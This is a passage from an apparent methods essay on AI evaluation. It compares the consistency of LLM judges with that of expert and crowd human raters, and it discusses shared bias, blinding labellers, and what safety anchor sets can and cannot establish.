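These corrections treat human labels as correct, but people also disagree and make mistakes. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found weighted kappas of only 0.31 to 0.50 between human raters of machine-written summaries. Adjusting for the raters' severity and how they used the scale changed which systems ranked highest.

LLM judges can even be more consistent than experts. On SummEval, Anand divided the variance in raters' preferences for particular systems by the variance between the systems themselves. The last column gives the ceiling that each ratio implies for a single rater:

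| Raters | Rater-by-system variance relative to system variance | Single-rater ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges | 0.07 to 0.13 | 0.88 to 0.93 |
| Experts | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Crowd workers | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Replacing LLM judges with people would therefore make a comparison less precise and more expensive. But this does not show that the LLM judges are more accurate, because a shared bias would also make them agree. Experts who disagree at random can still be correct on average, and adding experts brings their average score closer to the correct one.

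Human labels are useful mainly because people are unlikely to make all the same errors as LLM judges. If people and LLM judges consistently disagree about one generator, at least one group is biased for or against it, but the labels alone do not show which. If both groups favour apologetic answers, comparing them will not reveal the bias.

Random human errors matter less in a comparison if they affect both generators equally. For example, if people wrongly labelled 1% of safe answers as failures, Alder and Birch would still be tied. Labellers should not know which model wrote an answer or what the judge decided, so that their errors don't favour one generator. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which could have biased the human labels towards it.

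An anchor set with a random sample of answers and several independent labellers can establish how often qualified people applying a particular rubric would call each generator's answers unsafe. It does not establish whether those answers would cause harm. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. A claim about actual danger would need labels from specialists who can check the instructions.
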